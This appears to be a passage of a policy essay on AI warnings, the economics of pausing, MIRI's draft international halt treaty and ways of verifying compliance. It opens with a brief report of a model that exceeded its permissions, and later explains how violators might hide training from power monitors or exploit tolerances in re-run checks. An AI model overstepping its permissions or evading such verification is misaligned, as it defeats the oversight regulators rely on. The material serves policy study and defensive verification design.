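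OpenAI had a commercial reason as well as a safety reason to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, because few customers want to give their passwords to a model that exceeds its permissions. The September pause is better evidence of restraint, because Altman and Brockman say it hurt the company's competitive position. But OpenAI chose when to stop and will decide when its safeguards are good enough to resume. The episode reveals little about what a company would do if its model were dangerous to outsiders but reliable and profitable for its customers.

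### How much to believe a warning

A developer that ignores a warning may be reckless, or it may have received many false ones. Probability theory can help to separate the two cases. Suppose that 1% of new frontier models have a dangerous flaw, and that an evaluator warns about 80% of the dangerous models but also, by mistake, about 10% of the safe ones. Out of 1,000 models, 10 are dangerous and the evaluator flags 8 of them. It also flags 99 of the 990 safe models. Only 8 of the 107 warnings are correct, so a model that has received a warning has a 7.5% chance of being dangerous. In general, if p is the share of dangerous models, d the detection rate and f the false alarm rate,

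P(dangerous, given a warning) = dp / (dp + f(1 − p)).

A second, independent evaluator with the same accuracy would flag 6.4 of the 8 dangerous models and 9.9 of the 99 safe ones. The probability of danger after two warnings is therefore 6.4 / 16.3, or about 39%. A third warning would raise it to about 84%.

The second warning adds this much only if the evaluators make mistakes independently. Two institutes that use the same benchmark may both mistake the same harmless behaviour for a sign of danger. Suppose that, once the first evaluator has flagged a model, the second also flags it in 90% of cases if it is dangerous and in 50% if it is safe. The probability that the model is dangerous after two warnings is then only about 13%. Newspaper reports that repeat one evaluator's finding add no evidence, however many there are.

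Better tests can help more than additional warnings. If the evaluator cut its false alarms from 10% to 1% and still caught as many dangerous models, a model that drew a single warning would have a 45% chance of being dangerous. That is a reason to give evaluators full access to a model and enough time to study it.

These figures are illustrative, and nobody knows the true ones. The starting probability is the most disputed. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right about superintelligence, it is close to 100% for the first system at that level, and the absence of a warning would provide little reassurance. Even three warnings may not convince someone who considers the danger negligible.

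### When a pause is worth its cost

A 7.5% chance of danger can be enough to justify a pause. Let p now stand for the probability of danger after any warnings, L for the loss if nobody acts, C for the cost of pausing, and r for the share of the danger that a pause removes. Without a pause, the expected loss is pL. With one, it is C + p(1 − r)L. Pausing is therefore better when

prL > C, or p > C / (rL).

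Suppose that a pause costs $1 billion and halves the chance of a disaster that would cost $100 billion. The pause is worthwhile if the probability of danger exceeds 2%. The initial probability of 1% is too low to justify a pause, but one warning raises it enough. If the disaster would cost $10 billion, the required probability rises to 20%, and the developer should wait for a second warning.

Checking this against the 1,000 models gives the same answer. Pausing after every warning would cost $107 billion, and 99 of the 107 pauses would be unnecessary. The other eight would prevent four disasters on average, saving $400 billion in the first case and only $40 billion in the second. Pausing after every warning can therefore be the right policy even if nearly every pause is unnecessary, although developers will remember the unnecessary ones.

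If nobody investigates the warning during a pause, the pause only postpones the danger, and r is close to zero. It could even be negative if a more careless competitor took the lead in the meantime. When L is human extinction, the formula can justify a pause even if the probability is tiny, with or without a warning. Critics distrust the calculation for this reason, because a speculative disaster of unlimited size could then justify almost anything. Supporters of a halt reply that the probability is not tiny. The dispute is then about p and r, and one more warning is unlikely to settle it.

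### Fatigue and self-interest

People who hear many false alarms start to ignore real ones too. In 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, primitive by present standards, for fear that people would misuse it. It released the model nine months later and reported no strong evidence of misuse. Sceptics still cite the case. They could add that models far stronger than GPT-4 have appeared since the 2023 letter without a catastrophe. The lack of a catastrophe is weak evidence against a warning of a small risk, because an event with a 1% chance usually does not happen, but the public rarely judges warnings that way.

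Repeated warnings can also fail when the people who receive them believe them but have not agreed how to respond. On November 22, 2026, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that he found it hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than them. Representative Yassamin Ansari shared his essay and asked how many more warnings lawmakers needed.

A cheap first response is the best remedy for warning fatigue. If inspecting a training run for a day costs $10 million and halves the risk of a $100 billion disaster, the inspection is worthwhile even if the probability of disaster is just 0.02%. A company could inspect after every serious alert and reserve long pauses for dangers that the inspection confirms. It has to set this rule in advance. When the June alert came, the OpenAI staff on call had to decide for themselves whether to interrupt a test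 that colleagues wanted to finish.

Some critics also suspect that developers issue warnings out of self-interest. A company that calls its product dangerously powerful also advertises its power, and strict rules may suit a company that can afford to comply with them. Governments have alleged geopolitical motives as well. Trump called fears about AI's threat to human existence a "sick conspiracy" to help China, while ChinaTechNews reported that Chinese officials and state-backed media described Amodei's warnings as fearmongering meant to help the United States. These two accusations contradict each other, and neither bears on whether the warnings are true.

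Self-interest does weaken a warning as evidence. Suppose a company would warn about 80% of dangerous models but, for publicity, also about 60% of safe ones. Its warning would raise the probability that a model is dangerous from 1% to only 1.3%. A warning deserves more weight when the sender gives something up to make it. Coxon gave up his job, and NDTV reported that he left before his shares in Anthropic had vested. His sacrifice is good evidence that he was sincere, but a sincere person can still be wrong. Regulators can avoid having to judge the sender's motives by asking for the test results behind a warning and having someone else repeat the test.

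## International agreements to halt development

If a warning persuaded the United States to halt its developers, China's could carry on, and so could any company willing to move abroad. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimated that the nearest Chinese company might catch up about six months into an American pause. If both countries halted, with no enforcement elsewhere, the next contender might take a couple of years to catch up. Superintelligence could take longer, because the existing frontier may still be some way from it and followers might slow down once they had no leader to copy. Even so, a national halt would probably provide years at most, and the four researchers, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), think the world may need decades.

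### Why each state waits for the other

Suppose two states each choose whether to halt development or race. In the table below, the first number in each cell is the value of the outcome to state A, and the second is its value to state B. The numbers are invented, and higher is better.

| | B halts | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A halts** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both states like a mutual halt best. But if A expects B to race, A should race too, because racing would give it 2 and halting would give it 0. Game theorists call this an assurance game, since each side will cooperate if it is sure enough that the other will. If p is the probability that B halts, A can expect 4p from halting and 3p + 2(1 − p) from racing. Halting is better only if p is above two thirds, so two governments that both want a halt may still race out of distrust.

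Verification makes halting less risky. Suppose a state has an 80% chance of discovering a violation early enough to resume racing, in which case both states get a payoff of 2. Halting alone is then worth 1.6 on average instead of 0, and racing alone is worth 2.2 instead of 3. State A should now halt if it thinks there is more than an 18% chance that B will, so the states don't need to trust each other much if they can detect violations in time.

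Penalties matter most when a state would rather win the race than share a halt. A government that believes it could control a superintelligence might value racing alone at 5. Without verification, it would race whatever its rival did. If q is the chance of discovery and F is the penalty for a violator, keeping a mutual halt is better than cheating when

q(3 + F) > 1.

Inspectors have to catch more than a third of violations when there is no penalty, and more than a fifth when the penalty is 2. Heavy penalties can therefore partly make up for weak inspection, if the violator believes others will impose them.

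Yudkowsky and Soares think that everyone dies if anyone builds superintelligence. If they are right, both versions of the game are wrong, because every outcome except a mutual halt is worth 0 to both sides and a state loses nothing by halting alone. President Trump appears to hold the opposite view. He told reporters in November, "Whoever wins SI wins" (quoted in Frudd (2026), *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*). Better inspections could reassure a government that fears being cheated, but a government that expects to win also has to change its mind about the value of winning or face a penalty large enough to outweigh it.

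### The coalition and its limits on training

MIRI's draft agreement, published in November 2025, has fifteen articles. The United States and China would lead a coalition that other countries could join. At first, they would be the only members of its Executive Council, which would decide by consensus, so each would have a veto. A Coalition Technical Body would track chips, coordinate inspections and propose changes to the limits. Its director-general could change the limits immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it.

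An earlier version gave other countries more power. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, the website of Yudkowsky and Soares' book, proposed an International Superintelligence Agency with a council of 15 states. These would have been the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten members elected by other countries. Most decisions needed only a majority, so the other members could have outvoted the United States and China together. The later draft is more realistic about what those two governments would accept, but less attractive to everyone else. Its council could amend the agreement alone, while other members could only recommend changes and attend a review conference every three years.

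The table below lists the limits on training. The last column gives the time needed on 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025.

| Operations used in training | Rule | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10<sup>22</sup> | No permission needed | Up to about a week |
| 10<sup>22</sup> to 10<sup>24</sup> | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve | Up to two years |
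| Above 10<sup>24</sup> | Forbidden | More than two years |
| Above 10<sup>23</sup>, to train an existing model further | Forbidden | More than ten weeks |

The ban's computation threshold is a tenth of the EU AI Act's and a hundredth of the FRONTIER Act's. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above it, including DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model trained with about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. People could keep using these models, partly because nobody can recall published weights. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much computation it takes to produce a dangerous model, and they would rather stop development too early than too late.

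Before a training run between the two main thresholds, the developer would have to show inspectors its code and data, and it could use only training methods from an approved list. Under the earlier draft, a run counted as approved if the agency did not respond within 30 days. The later draft requires written consent from both governments' inspectors at the site, so either government could block a rival's medium-sized project by refusing to sign. The technical body could make exceptions for purposes such as medicine, self-driving vehicles and safety tests.

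The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, much as the Sanders-Casar bill does. It adds a presumption that unauthorized training beyond the limits is an attempt to build superintelligence. An inspector would need to prove only that a training run was too large, which is far easier than proving what the finished model could have done.

### Control of chips and research

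Each member would have 120 days to locate every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s and place it in a declared, monitored facility. Large data centres could stay where they are, and owners would keep their chips and could still run existing models on them. Members would also monitor chip factories and stop production wherever monitoring was impossible. The supply chain makes this easier because it depends on a few companies. Nvidia designs most AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them on machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes, as MIRI's *Summary* points out.

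China claims Taiwan and would be very unlikely to accept it as a member state. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the arrangement for nuclear inspections. Taiwan does not belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it allows inspections under a three-way agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

If an agreement lets countries keep their chips, a government that broke it could start a forbidden training run quickly, whereas it might need a decade or more to rebuild if members had dismantled their chips and factories. But the other members could also resume quickly, and in the game above, a state that can restart in time loses less by trusting a government that cheats.

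Even perfect control of chips would not be enough, because training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10<sup>24</sup> operations now would take 10<sup>22</sup> in about 4.2 years. Anyone with 16 H100s could then train it in a week without permission.

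The draft therefore restricts research into more efficient training, better AI chips, and ways to spread training across many sites. Members would have to prevent anyone under their jurisdiction from doing, funding, publishing or teaching prohibited work, though research on specific applications such as medical diagnosis would remain legal. The authors think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the frontier, few enough for governments to interview them and track their employment. They also recommend incentives, citing a centre founded in 1994 that kept former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful work.

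American courts might not allow a ban on publication. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produced it, even outside the government. In 1979 the government used this law to try to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule on free speech. A ban on papers about machine learning would affect many more people and would raise the free speech question again.

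The draft assumed that existing models could not do much to advance the creation of superintelligence, so companies could safely keep running them. That assumption has also weakened since 2025. The draft warned that once models could automate much of AI research, an agreement would have to control what models do after training as well, which is harder to check. METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that this point is now much closer. If a halt began in 2027 and let companies run their 2026 models freely, those models might keep discovering better methods despite the research ban.

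### Getting in and getting out

Scher and colleagues do not expect governments to accept all this at once. They describe six possible stages:

1. The United States and China declare certain uses of AI off limits, such as starting cyberattacks on power grids and hospitals, and begin to track chips at home.
2. They set up secure channels, tell each other about large training runs in advance, and exchange confidential reports on their most consequential systems each year.
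3. They negotiate limits and test ways to check them.
4. The full agreement takes effect and other countries join.
5. Researchers work on making superintelligence safe, while governments prepare for its effects on jobs and power.
6. The world builds superintelligence with those solutions in place.

The two governments' incident channel and November understanding on military AI cover small parts of the first two stages, but the governments have announced no exchange of reports and no advance notice of training runs. Negotiation could also take too long. The START treaty of 1991, which limited American and Soviet nuclear arsenals, followed nine years of intermittent talks. If Mowshowitz's naive extrapolation is right, full recursive self-improvement is less than a year away, so the governments would have to move through the stages much faster than in past arms control.

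The agreement would have no expiry date. The suggested conditions for ending the halt are a safety research field with a record of solving alignment problems over several years, a consensus that its methods would work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a cautious development project under global monitoring. A member could leave earlier with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to give up its large chip clusters or make them permanently inoperable. If it then tried to build superintelligence, it would face the same enforcement measures as any other non-member.

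Some people who would prefer a "controlled takeoff", in which governments let AI advance slowly under supervision, object that MIRI's draft has no exit plan. Like Amodei, they argue that safety researchers learn more from capable models, and they add that such models can help with the research. A halt that freezes both the models and much of the research could therefore postpone the discoveries needed to end it. Meanwhile, the agreement would become harder to maintain as governments change and more countries acquire chips. If alignment turned out to need only a few years of work with better models, the halt would have wasted time that might not be available later.

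Defenders reply that the way out of a halt is the Executive Council's power to raise the limits when developers produce credible evidence of safety. Safety researchers who needed a larger experiment could ask for an exception, and officials in ten or twenty years would know far better than today's drafters what evidence to require. Scher and colleagues also doubt that AI can do the hardest safety research for people, because early systems may not be good enough and later ones that are may be too dangerous to use.

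The reply shows that the agreement could end, but it does not explain where the evidence would come from. The conditions have no measurable standards. Because the council needs consensus, either government could also prolong the halt for reasons unrelated to safety. A better draft would fund safety research, list experiments that may use more computation, and require the council to give reasons when it rejects a request.

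### Other ways to organize a halt

An older proposal, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), also sets a limit of 10<sup>24</sup> operations. It would ban AI systems above that limit and regulate those above 10<sup>21</sup>. The ban covers possession and use as well as development, so it would have outlawed GPT-4, which millions of people were already using. MIRI's draft would place fewer restrictions on users, but much stricter ones on research.

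The larger difference is in enforcement. Under Miotti's treaty, states would report their own large concentrations of chips and promise to negotiate in good faith over an agency that could check them. A state could therefore be bound by the ban before anyone could inspect its rivals, which is what governments fear. The treaty does include a practical requirement that MIRI's lacks, which is that each state prepare and regularly rehearse an emergency plan for stopping a training run or withdrawing a model. OpenAI's slow response in the summer of 2026 suggests that such drills would be worthwhile even without a halt.

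Supporters of this approach usually propose an agency modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an idea that UN Secretary-General António Guterres backed in 2023. The IAEA has promoted peaceful nuclear technology since 1957, and it inspects nuclear sites to confirm that nobody is diverting material to weapons. It cannot close a reactor or punish a government. Its board reports violations to the Security Council, where a permanent member can veto action against an ally. An AI agency built this way could warn of a forbidden project, but powerful states would still have to stop it.

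A third design would let one international project build the most advanced systems and forbid everyone else from doing so. Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed such a body in 2023 under the name Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC. Governments would give up the race in return for a share in the project. The project could study powerful models while the halt continued elsewhere, which gives this design a clearer way to end the halt than MIRI's. But it also concentrates the most dangerous work and the greatest power in a single project, which could still lose control of what it built. Scher and colleagues reject a joint project as a first step because no international body knows how to align a superintelligence either.

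### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 the United States proposed a monopoly of this kind for nuclear energy. Bernard Baruch, its delegate to the UN Atomic Energy Commission, called for an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity, starting with uranium mines. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working, and no country would be able to use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for a violation.

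Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which states would first ban and destroy nuclear weapons and then discuss controls. His proposal also kept the veto. In December the commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan could not work without Soviet consent, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

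Each side asked the other to halt first. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory to inspectors and abandon its bomb project while the United States still had bombs, and Gromyko's would have required the United States to disarm before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was doing. Stalin also had strong reasons to want a bomb whatever the Americans promised, so distrust was probably not the only obstacle.

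MIRI's draft avoids some of these difficulties because both leading states would consolidate their chips in the same 120 days and both would keep a veto. But the country with the best models when the halt began would keep them, along with more chips to run them on. China might see this as a repeat of Baruch's offer, with the American advantage made permanent. American critics could object that the United States would give up the chance to extend its lead. Scher and colleagues list the loss of that lead among the drawbacks.

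### What held the Non-Proliferation Treaty together

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, has helped limit the spread of nuclear weapons. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the following decade. Nine have them today, and 191 states have joined the treaty. Four of the nine armed themselves outside it: India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

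The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty let the five countries that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 keep their arsenals, while the other members promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. In return, those members gained access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise that the five would negotiate towards disarmament. Despite their rivalry, neither the United States nor the Soviet Union wanted more nuclear powers. Many countries that could have built a bomb had little need for one because an ally protected them. Inspectors could also look for plutonium and enriched uranium, which are hard to make and which a weapon requires in kilogram quantities.

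MIRI's draft copies much of this bargain. Only members could own large clusters of AI chips, and they would accept inspection in return. The comparison is weaker in four other respects.

First, the NPT can survive failures, but an agreement to prevent superintelligence could not survive even one if superintelligence is as dangerous as MIRI believes. Suppose that ten states are able to build a superintelligence, and that each has an independent 1% chance of doing so secretly in any year. The chance that at least one succeeds within 30 years is 1 − 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 95%, so the agreement could fail even if it looked excellent by nuclear standards.

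The NPT also required most of its members to forgo weapons they did not have, while a halt would require the leaders in AI development to stop. Treaties that made countries give up weapons they already had are closer precedents. In 1922 the main naval powers agreed in Washington to scrap dozens of large warships. START later limited the United States and the Soviet Union to 6,000 nuclear warheads each, so each had to retire more than 4,000. Such limits can hold for a while and then fail. Japan announced in 1934 that it would leave the naval agreement, and a new naval race followed.

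Frontier models also differ from nuclear weapons in that private companies build them and sell them to the public, whereas governments controlled nuclear weapons from the start. A halt would hurt shareholders and customers, who could lobby against it. Everyone could see what a nuclear bomb did to Hiroshima, while experts still disagree about whether superintelligence would be catastrophic.

A country that secretly builds a nuclear bomb gains a weapon it can control. If uncontrolled superintelligence would kill its makers too, a government that understood this would have no reason to cheat on an AI agreement. The agreement would then mainly have to stop governments that did not believe in this danger, and they are also the least likely to join.

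### What governments have said

Neither the American nor the Chinese government has endorsed a halt. According to VOA, Trump said at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November that AI was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements". Treasury Secretary Bessent said that the United States had to stay ahead, and that American laboratories at the frontier were its best defence against Chinese models. By this argument, the United States has no reason to halt unless its officials come to see American laboratories as a danger too.

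Trump's position is not completely fixed. According to Frudd, he told Fox News after the summit that he and President Xi Jinping both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but he ruled out any that would destroy trillions of dollars of value. A cap at 10<sup>24</sup> operations would almost certainly do so. A treaty would also need the support of two thirds of the Senate, the same share needed to override a veto. A president could conclude an agreement without the Senate, but a successor could abandon it just as easily.

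Chinese leaders talk more readily about international rules. Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control, according to the Xinhua account quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). But keeping AI under human control need not mean halting its development, and Chinese officials and state-backed media dismissed Amodei's call for a slower pace as a trick to help the United States. Bessent thinks China is probably many years behind in chips, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. If Chinese leaders agree, they may distrust any proposal to stop now, but they might also welcome one because it would end a race they expected to lose.

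#### The Shenzhen understanding

The public knows about the understanding that Trump and Xi reached on November 19 mainly from Bessent's CNBC interview the next day, and his wording leaves unclear what it covers. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. He then said that no "major military operation" should begin without a person involved, as The Straits Times reports. A drone that chose and attacked a single vehicle by itself would break the first rule but probably not the second.

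Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations. The machine would then effectively make the decisions, even with a human involved in each one.

The understanding is still a modest success, because it goes further than the two countries' 2024 agreement to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. But it restricts how armed forces use AI and does not limit how capable AI becomes. Bessent said it had nothing to do with competition between the two countries, which helps explain why they could agree on it, whereas a halt would directly affect that competition.

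#### The United Nations and the G20

The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic took their warnings to the UN Security Council on September 23, AP reported. In 2004 the Council's Resolution 1540 required every state to prohibit private groups from acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. A similar resolution could in principle require every state to forbid large training runs, including states that would never sign a treaty, which no coalition can do. But the United States and China can each veto such a resolution, so the Council could not impose a bargain on them, though it could extend one they had made to the rest of the world.

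On November 30, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that AI was at a tipping point and that he wanted the G20 to agree on a "Manchester compact" at the summit he will host on November 27–28, 2027. He cited a letter from Britain's AI Security Institute, which found "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

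IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* lists four proposed safeguards: human control of AI systems, openness about risks and incidents, independent assessment of companies, and public benefit. None of them would stop development, but they could prepare for a halt, because governments that had agreed on how to assess models would have less to negotiate later. The institute plans to publish proposed technical standards before the G20 meets in Miami in December.

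Burnham needs American and Chinese approval for a compact covering the whole group. AP's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) contrasts his position with Trump's claim that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. A Politico analysis summarized in enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* quotes a senior figure familiar with the British talks who wants something close to a "coalition of the willing". According to the analysis, Burnham will probably avoid any major move in Miami and begin with private talks.

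A coalition without the United States and China could not order those countries' developers to stop. It might have some influence through the supply chain, because the Netherlands makes machines that advanced chip factories need, and South Korea and Japan supply other essential parts. If these three suppliers made sales conditional on safety checks, they could slow the growth of computing power in both countries. They have never done this to the United States, which protects all three militarily, and they would need to be very frightened of AI to try.

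## Checking that an agreement is being kept

Under an agreement like MIRI's, inspectors would have to detect undeclared chips, forbidden training on declared chips, forbidden research, and models stolen or smuggled abroad, all while there is still time to respond. Research and models are much easier to hide than chips because they are information, whereas chips are physical objects that inspectors can count.

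The time inspectors have depends on how many chips a violator uses. In training, a modern AI chip performs about 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second, and

training time = total operations / (number of chips × operations per second per chip).

MIRI's draft would allow training runs of up to 10<sup>24</sup> operations. A run of that size takes about 29 days on 1,000 chips, so annual inspections could miss it entirely. On 16 chips, the most that anyone could keep outside a monitored facility, it would take about five years, or about two with faster, less precise arithmetic. A single small cluster is therefore less of a worry, at least until training methods improve.

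### Following chips from the factory

The bottlenecks at TSMC and ASML make new chips the easiest to control. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, add another: only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. A tracking system would work as follows:

1. Inspectors at the factory count the finished chips and record the identity of each.
2. The record follows every chip through testing, packaging and delivery to a declared data centre.
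3. An owner who wants to move a chip outside the system needs permission, which the authorities normally refuse.
4. Inspectors return without notice and check that a random sample of the chips is still there.

Inspectors need to check only a small sample of the chips. Suppose a company has declared 100,000 chips and secretly removed 1,000 of them, enough for the 29-day run. If inspectors check n chips at random, the chance of finding at least one missing is about 1 − 0.99<sup>n</sup>. Checking 300 chips gives a 95% chance of discovery, and checking 460 gives 99%.

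Manufacturers already keep sales records and governments license exports, but no international register of AI chips exists. Smugglers exploit the gaps. According to The Straits Times' *Five ways the US and China clash over AI* (2026), the US Justice Department has charged Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, with helping to send servers containing advanced Nvidia chips to China. He has pleaded not guilty. A White House official has also accused the Chinese developer Moonshot AI of illegally obtaining Nvidia chips and using them remotely through Thailand. Counting chips would not expose remote use, because the chips stay at their registered location, so data centres would also have to record who rents their chips.

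In November 2026 the United States and nine partners promised to work together against the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology, as VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reports. Japan and South Korea signed, but Taiwan, home to TSMC, and the Netherlands, home to ASML, are not on the list. A tracking system without these two countries would miss the places where counting is easiest.

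### Chips that are already in use

Tracking new chips does not reveal where the old ones are. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China without naming owners. The remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Knowing who owns a chip does not always reveal which building it is in. Epoch AI had located data centres holding just 15% of the total, though it looked only for large ones.

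The existing stock is about 20 million chips, so even a register that covered 99.9% of them would leave out some 20,000, enough for twenty simultaneous forbidden runs of a thousand chips each. If tracking works, the problem should shrink with time, because hidden chips eventually fail and their owners could not replace them.

Satellites can help find large data centres, which need conspicuous cooling equipment, and analysts can compare the images with building permits and company documents. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites reliably detect facilities that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. A thousand of these chips would use roughly one megawatt, about as much as 800 American homes. Electricity companies could report unusual customers of that size, but many factories use as much electricity. Satellite images also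 cannot show whether a data centre is training a model or storing photographs.

Satellites and analysts are already available, but there is no reliable way to find small sites. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for small sites to be the first part of any agreement to fail as inspectors have to look for smaller amounts of computing.

### What a declared data centre is doing

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they can visit to compare the machines with the register, trace the cables that connect them, and fit seals and cameras, and they can come back unannounced. This requires trained people and a legal right of entry but little new technology. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that such access can often replace technical methods that are not ready. If inspectors still could not tell what the chips were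 doing, the agreement could require the owner to switch them off.

Permanent inspectors in every data centre would be expensive and unwelcome, so researchers are looking for ways to check from a distance. One of the more promising is to measure electricity use, which could help distinguish training from answering customers' requests. During training, the chips alternate between computing together and exchanging results, and their power consumption rises and falls with this cycle, about once a second. Answering requests produces no such steady rhythm.

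*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents software that looks for the rhythm of training in readings from a meter on the building's power supply. When the operator did not try to hide the training, the software detected at least 96% of runs from five-minute recordings, with a false alarm rate of 1%. At that rate, a site doing only permitted work would set off about three alarms a day, so inspectors would do better to judge a whole day's readings together. Concealment can work for short periods, but the most effective method failed in at least 87% of cases over a day, and in small experiments it multiplied the computation needed by roughly two to four. All the power readings were simulated, and other machinery with a similar rhythm could trigger the alarm.

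Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, took real measurements on a smaller scale, recording 23.4 hours of electric current with a coil fitted around the supply. His software flagged at least 99.9% of the intervals that contained forbidden training, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, 1,000 chips with separate monitors would produce about 2,700 false alarms a day. The software also has to learn from a recording of permitted work, and if that recording is corrupted, it can miss hidden training without any sign of a fault.

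#### Checking a training run without seeing its secrets

A power meter can show that training is happening but not whether the run follows the rules. For that, inspectors need to check the code and data, which the developer wants to keep secret. One solution relies on hashes. A hash is a short string that a computer calculates from a file. Any change to the file changes the string, and nobody can reconstruct the file from it. The procedure would be:

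1. During training, the developer regularly saves the model's weights and gives the inspectors a hash of each saved copy, along with hashes of the code and data.
2. The inspectors later choose a few stretches of the run at random.
3. The developer loads the files for those stretches into a small cluster of computers that both sides guard, and the cluster confirms that they match the hashes.
4. The cluster repeats the training and compares the result with the next saved copy.
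5. The inspectors learn only whether the results agree. They then add up all the declared work and check that it accounts for the time and electricity the chips used.

The developer cannot invent a harmless record of what it ran afterwards, because the inspectors already hold the hashes. But repeated runs can differ slightly, since chips may round numbers in a different order. Inspectors therefore have to tolerate small differences, which a cheating developer might exploit. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists detecting code and data designed to fool such a check among the unsolved problems.

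The final step also depends on catching undeclared work. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device on every connection between a data centre and the outside world. The device would store hashes of the traffic but not its content, and inspectors could later check the operator's records against those hashes. It would not detect a hidden transmitter, so someone would still have to search the building for one.

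Engineers have begun to build these systems. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by the engineering firm Amodo, describes the firm's pilot, which combines network taps with repeated computation on one rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Another company, Lucid Computing, runs a test site with H100 servers, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks and publishes both its successes and its failures. The paper is a company's account of its own field, and one rack is far smaller than a data centre with 100,000 chips.

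#### Mechanisms inside the chip

A chip could do some of the checking itself. When it starts up, it would check that nobody had altered its basic software. It would then keep a log of its work and sign the log with a secret key that the manufacturer had stored inside it, so that inspectors could confirm the log came from that chip. Some designs would also require a licence that expires, so a chip whose owner left the agreement would eventually stop working.

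The same key can show roughly where a chip is. A trusted server sends the chip a message, and the chip signs a reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the message was sent, the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometres away by cable. That is precise enough to tell Singapore from Shenzhen, but the check only works if nobody has extracted the key.

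Baker and colleagues note that some chips already have basic versions of these security features, because customers want protection against hackers. Nobody has shown that the features can withstand a government that owns the chip and has years to attack it, and older chips may need replacing. A country must also trust the manufacturer. Free Times' *U.S. Bans Anthropic Models as AI Arms Race Drives Need for Verification* (2026) traces some of China's scepticism to 2025, when American lawmakers suggested tracking AI chips and disabling them remotely. Requiring several governments to approve any shutdown would reduce that scepticism, but only if China could verify that the chips enforced this rule.

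### Stolen and smuggled models

A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte and fits on a pocket-sized drive. Data centres can limit and log what leaves over the network, and guards can search people at the door. After a theft, however, inspectors would probably learn about the copy only from an informant, from intelligence, or by finding it running on someone's chips.

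An agreement could allow monitored chips to run only approved models, but inspectors would need to know which model a chip was running. Anthropic and its partners have built a prototype called FlashProve that produces a mathematical proof that a particular model wrote a particular reply, without revealing the model's weights. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that this took about 72 times as much chip capacity as normal use. Because of this overhead, inspectors could require proofs for a sample of replies but not for all of them. FlashProve does not cover training, and someone running a stolen model on hidden chips would not use it.

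Distillation, in which a developer trains a model on another model's answers, can reproduce abilities without theft of weights. The US government accuses several Chinese companies of doing this on an industrial scale, which China denies. The two governments would have to agree on what counts as improper copying before inspectors could look for it.

### The study of research restrictions

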